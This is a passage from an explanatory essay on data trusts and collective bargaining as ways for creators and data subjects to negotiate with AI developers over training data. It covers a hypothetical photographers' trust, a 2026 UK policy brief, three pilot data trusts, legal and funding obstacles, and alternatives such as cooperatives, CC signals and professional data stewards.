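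Contributors may also have little left to withhold. Stack Overflow's users posted their answers under an irrevocable licence that allows reuse with credit. If US courts keep treating training as fair use, a trust there would mostly sell what scrapers can't get, such as unpublished work, original files, careful descriptions and a steady supply of new material. In the EU, an effective opt-out would make published work worth bargaining over too. A trust's bargaining power might therefore range from strong to almost none, depending on the country.

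Creative work and personal data also overlap. A portrait belongs to the photographer under copyright law, but it contains personal data about the sitter. Solow-Niederman (2026) argues that AI companies exploit the tensions between privacy and copyright law, which now cover much of the same data. A trust that combined privacy rights and copyright might make this harder, but the photographer could not sign away the sitter's rights.

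*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* adapts data trusts from personal data to training data in a different way. Its trustees would scrape the internet themselves and manage the collection on behalf of the public. People would not have to join, but they would have little choice between trusts.

### An illustration: a photographers' trust

Suppose that 5,000 photographers form a trust and bring in a million pictures, an average of 200 each. These figures are invented. The trustee opts all the pictures out of AI training, and a developer then asks for a licence. After consulting the members, the trustee offers the following terms:

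- The developer pays $2 per picture per year.
- It may not let users request images in the style of a living member by name.
- It reports which models used the pictures.
- Its image search links to the photographers' own sites.

The developer agrees to pay $2 million a year for two years. The trust keeps 10% for its costs, so a member with 200 pictures receives $360 a year. That is not enough to live on, and for many members the links and the ban on imitation may be worth more than the money. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* suggests a similar process for credit, in which creators, users and intermediaries negotiate the criteria for their field and then test whether the result meets their goals.

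Ana, a wildlife photographer with 600 pictures in the trust, would receive $1,080 a year but doesn't want any company to train on her work. If the trust's founding terms rule out commercial training, the trustee can't sign the deal, however many members like it. If the terms allow it, Ana can still keep her pictures out of this licence, provided the members wrote that option into the terms. Otherwise she can leave and take her rights to a trust that licenses only to public research or refuses AI training altogether.

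If she left, the contract could require the developer to drop her pictures from its next training run, but the current model would keep whatever it had learned from them. Had she acted alone from the start, the developer would have lost 0.06% of the collection and probably not noticed. If a third of the members left with her, neither the trustee nor the developer could ignore it. Easy exit helps members hold the trustee accountable, but it also weakens the trust's bargaining position, because a developer can wait for the members to fall out or buy from a less demanding trust.

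Programmers might ask for something other than money. A programmers' trust could license its members' code on condition that the AI developer regularly publish useful solutions from the private chats that have largely replaced Stack Overflow, with users' permission and with personal details removed. Delacroix doesn't propose this, but it would address the loss of publicly available solutions, which payment alone would not.

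### The February 2026 policy brief

In a brief, Tanya Aplin, Marta Arisi and colleagues brought these ideas into the British debate over AI and copyright. Aplin is an intellectual property scholar at King's College London, and Arisi is a researcher at Sciences Po Law School in Paris. The brief came out of a workshop at King's in October 2025 with legal scholars, journalists, creative professionals and policymakers.

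The brief's first concern is that lawyers argue about infringement and economists about revenue, while culture is also a social good. It therefore recommends that governments assess how AI policy affects cultural diversity, creative livelihoods and the digital commons, as well as its direct economic effects. The UK Government's own assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared a few weeks later. It describes its purpose as evaluating "potential economic effects", the narrower approach the brief had warned about. However, Parliament had asked for an economic assessment, so this was not necessarily a rejection of the brief.

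Secrecy is another concern, because creators can't object to the use of their work if they don't know about it, and AI developers can't easily avoid AI-generated training data if nobody labels it. The brief recommends transparency throughout the development and use of AI, possibly including labels on what models produce, with international coordination so that companies don't move to the laxest country. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose copyrighted training works. The government was again cautious, replying in August 2026 that a review would look at best practice.

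The concern closest to Delacroix's earlier work is the imbalance of power. Aplin and colleagues argue that a well-designed opt-out would still leave individual creators, and even large rightsholders, too weak against the main AI developers. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticizes Szpunar's opinion on similar grounds. Szpunar assumes that publishers can bargain, but according to Schrepel, no competition authority has found that they can.

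The brief recommends that government help creators organise. Government could support bargaining bodies for particular sectors, pay for trials of data trusts or cooperatives, and clarify what groups may legally negotiate. Creators without the backing of a union or publisher would need access too. The final recommendation is that Britain lead on "socially sustainable AI governance" instead of competing to offer developers the broadest copyright exception. This is more an ambition than a policy, and it gives little guidance on what to do if developers respond by training abroad.

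Data trusts are less central to this proposal than to the 2019 article. The workshop's participants were most interested in collective bargaining, in which a union or similar body negotiates for a group of creators. A bargaining body doesn't need to hold its members' rights or owe them a trustee's strict loyalty, so it may be quicker to set up. But members have less protection if their negotiators make a bad deal. Delacroix is also enthusiastic about collective bargaining, and in the King's College London announcement she speaks of giving "artists, coders, and journalists genuine power to negotiate terms with AI companies".

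The joint brief leaves out two ideas from Delacroix's working paper: copyright as a privilege, and the danger that the public might lose access to AI tools, which she had considered arguably the greater threat. That omission affects who takes part in negotiations. Photographers and journalists could bargain collectively for better terms, and the developer could pass the cost on to users, who would have had no say in them.

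## Have such bodies worked, and what stands in their way?

The Data Trusts Initiative, a University of Cambridge programme that grew out of Delacroix and Lawrence's work, backed three pilots starting in 2022, which concerned a fishing town, a study of mothers and babies, and family doctors' records. None was designed to govern training data for generative AI, and there is no good evidence that any became a working data trust.

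### The three pilots

In Brixham, a small fishing town in Devon, the architects Natasha Nicholson and Pamela Charlick wanted residents to decide together how to use local data. Gardner (2022) lists health, environmental stewardship and net zero among the subjects they hoped to address. Prospect Brixham's *Our Data Our Place* (2022) announced a year-long pilot "to establish a community data trust", with workshops and a data competition.

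They established a community interest company, a British type of company that has to benefit a community. Companies House's *PROSPECT BRIXHAM CIC* shows that it dates from July 2022 and filed dormant accounts up to the end of 2023. This means it had no significant transactions, so another organisation presumably handled the pilot's money. A year later it had about £20,800 in the bank and owed the same amount, according to Endole's *Prospect Brixham Cic*.

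The company still exists, and the University of Plymouth's *Stories of Us* names it as a partner in a 2026 project that helps communities turn data into stories about their neighbourhoods. Company filings wouldn't show whether residents handed over data rights. But this seems to be useful local work, very different from a trustee bargaining with platforms.

The Born in Scotland Data Trust planned to look after data from a pilot birth cohort study, which collects health and social data from pregnant women and their children. A mother's consent at the start of such a study may have to cover years of research on a child who did not agree to it. Jessica Bell of the University of Warwick, who led the pilot, wanted participants, including young people, to have a continuing say.

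The University of Warwick's project aimed to build a pilot trust, according to *About the Project*. Its funding ran until 2025. The university's *Research Outputs* lists a blog, an animation and an infographic. *Data Trusts for Health Research* (Bell, 2025), the abstract of a cancelled conference talk, mentions findings on participants' preferences, professional trustees and the involvement of children, but not a trust in operation.

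The General Practice Data Trust produced the most detailed findings, although Redhead, Bowden and colleagues write in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (2024) that it "did not aim to establish a working data trust". In May 2021 the National Health Service (NHS) announced that it would collect family doctors' records across England for research and planning unless patients opted out. More than a million people opted out within a month, and the NHS put the programme on hold. Redhead and colleagues surveyed 184 patients and 86 doctors, interviewed 18 people and held two focus groups to find out why patients had opted out and whether a data trust might change their minds.

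Focus group participants generally wanted to help medical research, but they distrusted the system and disliked the thought of companies profiting from their records. They mostly liked the idea of a trust, though one feared "a compliant board of trustees". Participants were recruited through a patients' association newsletter, and many had experience of health care, so they may have held stronger views than most patients.

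Redhead and colleagues propose a charity whose members could appoint and remove trustees, though they doubt that the charity regulator has the resources to supervise it. A charity has to benefit the public, so these trustees would serve everyone who relies on the NHS, including people who contributed no data. In Delacroix and Lawrence's design, the trustee is loyal to the members instead. The charity would suit patients who want their data to benefit others, but not illustrators who want the best price for their drawings.

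The mass opt-out supports Delacroix's view of collective power better than any of the three pilots does, because it halted a government programme within weeks without a trustee. But an opt-out can only stop a programme, and Devaney (2023), who led the pilot, warns that the missing records could bias research because opt-out rates vary by region and age. A trust is supposed to move from refusal to negotiated terms, and none of the pilots reached that stage.

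### Can a trustee hold these rights?

The objection that data is not property and so cannot be held in trust is fairly weak. In the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Data Trusts and Defining Property*, property lawyer Ben McFarlane adds to Delacroix and Lawrence's reply by pointing out that English courts use the word "property" to answer several different questions. A contractual right to receive £100 is property when a court asks whether someone can hold it on trust, but not when the court asks whether a stranger who interferes with it is automatically liable. Lau, Penner and Wong (2020), whom McFarlane cites as allies, still call the data trust "a very rough beast indeed" in *The basics of private and public data trusts*.

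The harder question is whether people can transfer their GDPR rights to a trustee at all, which McFarlane calls a big "if". The EU's 2022 Data Governance Act makes such a transfer look less likely, because its preamble describes these rights as personal and says people cannot waive them.

A trustee could instead act with each member's authority, as a solicitor does when requesting a client's medical records. The trustee could then find out what data companies hold, but would have less to bargain with because members could cancel the authority at any time. This problem largely doesn't arise with copyright, so the most doubtful part of the 2019 design matters less for creative work than for personal data.

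The design also needs suitable data rights and a legal system that recognises trusts, and few places have both. According to a working paper from the Data Trusts Initiative (2021), Americans have few personal data rights under federal law, although American trust law is flexible. Most of continental Europe has the GDPR but lacks the common-law trust. Britain and Ireland have both. Even in England, a trust set up for a purpose rather than for particular people generally has to be charitable. McFarlane suggests avoiding this restriction by setting up the trust under the law of a place like the Cayman Islands, but that could make it harder to win the public confidence the body depends on.

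Other legal forms can do much of what a common-law trust does. Quebec has a civil-law trust that can hold rights for non-charitable purposes, and a cooperative can write duties of loyalty into its rules. Dependence on trust law is therefore a good argument against making the trust the standard form everywhere, but not against collective bargaining over data.

### Money and representation

Money is probably a more serious obstacle than law. All three pilots depended on grants, and in 2021 the Data Trusts Initiative listed long-term business models among the problems that data trusts still had to solve. Suppose a trustee needs £300,000 a year for a lawyer, a technologist, an administrator and an audit. That is £3 each for 100,000 members but £300 each for 1,000, about as much as a typical member of the invented photographers' trust earned in a year. Few people will join until membership is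 cheap, which requires many members. Public funding or automatic enrolment could solve this problem, but would bring the paternalism that Delacroix and Lawrence warned about.

A trustee also has to find out what the members want. *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance* (Milne, Sorbie and Dixon-Woods, 2021) describes several ways biobanks, which store samples and health data for research, have tried to do this. One panel that decided on access to eight British studies needed at least one of its two "study-facing" members at every meeting, but neither was a participant in those studies. The Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children went further, with a committee of 30 participants that met every two months and later a panel of teenagers. Milne and colleagues warn that involvement can become "a tokenistic quick fix" without clear rules on who is chosen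 and what they do.

Creators are harder to represent than patients in a study because nobody has a list of them. Many of the people whose forum answers trained a model wrote under pseudonyms, and they don't all want the same thing. Musicians and journalists already have unions, so they are likely to be represented before hobbyists are.

Two replies partly answer this objection. Some terms, such as disclosure of training data, also help creators outside the group that negotiated them. The Nordic countries have also long let representative collecting societies license the work of non-members in the same field, and those non-members can then claim payment. That could work for illustrators, but it's hard to see which society would represent people who answer programming questions for fun.

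### What developers pay for

When AI developers pay for data, they mostly pay whoever controls access to it. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly reported deals, 24 of which had OpenAI as the buyer. Only 16 deals had a public price, and those prices totalled $677.3 million. Six deals gave the people who had made the data a share of revenue, and the only public figure for any of those six was $2,500. Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and passed none of it on to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

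Jia and colleagues' conclusion that creators' royalties round to zero is too strong for the market as a whole, because 57 deals have no public price and 26 involve news, where publishers usually pay journalists salaries rather than royalties. It looks right for forum volunteers. Reddit can sell access because its users accept terms that give the company broad rights over their posts. Those users, like Stack Overflow's contributors, have little left to withhold, so a trust's main leverage would be the threat that they stop posting.

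How much a group can demand depends on what the developer would lose without it. Suppose two trusts hold equally good collections of bird photographs. Either collection would be worth $1 million to a developer, but having both would add nothing. The developer can threaten to buy from the other trust until the price is close to zero. If the trusts negotiated together, they could ask for up to $1 million.

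This is awkward for Delacroix and Lawrence, who want many competing trusts so that members have a choice. Competing trusts could still bargain jointly, but competition law may treat that as price-fixing. The 2026 brief's request that governments clarify what groups may negotiate is therefore important.

Jia and colleagues suggest a way for smaller groups to find out whether their data is scarce. A buyer would train small models with and without a group's data, measure the difference, and use it to estimate the benefit to a full-sized model. Groups whose data helped with the same task could then form a temporary union to sell it. Speakers of a rarely recorded dialect might benefit, but people with photographs of common subjects such as sunsets would not. Some problems remain unsolved, as a seller may give away too much before the sale, and a test on a small model may not predict results for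 other kinds of data or more complex tasks. The scheme also would not give contributors leverage over existing models.

### Cooperatives, signals and shared models

Some projects have performed many of a data trust's functions without a formal trust, but performing all of them "remains a challenge", according to Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021). It surveyed 45 people who ran or studied such projects.

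One of the report's case studies was Driver's Seat, a cooperative owned by ride-hailing and delivery drivers. It used members' work data to help them plan their shifts and sold information about traffic patterns to local governments. Members control a cooperative themselves, without an independent trustee. Driver's Seat could offer drivers something useful before it had any bargaining power, which is a big advantage over a trust that exists only to negotiate.

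Artists have come closest to a data trust for AI training. The Serpentine gallery's Choral Data Trust worked with 15 British choirs to build a training dataset, appointed a data steward and took legal advice on governance. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) describes it alongside the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative that artists formed when their gallery closed in 2023. TRANSFER's members keep their own archives, share a commission on sales and vote every quarter on who looks after the collection. The choirs had an advantage most creators lack, because they made their dataset specifically for training and no one could have scraped it beforehand.

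The choirs agreed to the training but have no say over who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition. Perry and colleagues think this gap is common. Creators have found ways to govern where their work is stored and how it circulates, but they rarely govern what a developer makes from it. Technical designs that leave data with its owners don't solve this. In federated learning, for example, each person's device does part of the training and sends only model updates to a central server, but whoever runs the server usually keeps the finished model.

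Perry and colleagues therefore want communities to decide who may use, change or share a model trained on their work. This addresses Delacroix's worry about public access, since a group could be paid fairly for its data and still be unable to afford the tool. Such control seems feasible for a small model that a few dozen artists train together, though somebody would still need the time and skill to maintain it. No single community could expect to control a frontier model trained on the work of millions of people. At most, it could use its licence to ask for something in return, such as cheap access.

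Creative Commons' CC signals take a much lighter approach. A creator attaches a statement of preference to a work, for instance that any model trained on it be released openly. The signals bind only developers who choose to honour them, as Perry and colleagues point out, and the record of robots.txt, which is also voluntary, is not encouraging. But signals cost very little and don't require anyone to join anything, so they suit hobbyists whom no union represents. If many people used the same signals, lawmakers would also have a ready-made standard to enforce.

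### Training data stewards

Delacroix has more recently turned to the shortage of people who could run such bodies. Her Centre for Data Futures launched the Data Empowerment Clinic on 23 October 2025 with money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which had also supported the Data Trusts Initiative. Students at the Clinic work with organisations in health, education and the creative industries. According to King's College London's *New Data Empowerment Clinic launches to tackle 'missing profession'* (2025), the centre and the Mozilla Foundation also developed a course that teaches the skills of a data steward, an independent professional who represents a community and negotiates over its data.

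Delacroix argues in *"Data steward" is just one of the missing 21st-century professions* that people whose data is used to train AI have almost nobody with a professional duty to them, as doctors have to patients and lawyers to defendants. Data protection officers serve the organisations that hold the data. She cites the backlash against UK Biobank's data-sharing plans, which came despite built-in consultation, as evidence that people also need representation. She wants universities to build a profession for this in years, although medicine took decades to become one.

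The Clinic addresses a real gap, but the comparison with medicine leaves out who would pay data stewards. Patients, insurers and governments pay doctors, but few communities have a budget for a data steward. Some of the Clinic's graduates may therefore end up as data protection officers for the organisations they trained to negotiate with. A profession also needs enforceable standards and a body that can expel people who break them. Delacroix acknowledges that how to work these out while the profession is still emerging is an open question.

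In July 2026 the centre held a workshop on another kind of institution, the Community Data Utility. King's College London invited participants to help "shape" one, so the design was evidently still open. The name suggests a service that local people could use without first organising and bargaining, which might ease the problem of low take-up. It would still need steady funding and would have to avoid the neglect of inputs that Cohen found in the public utility model.
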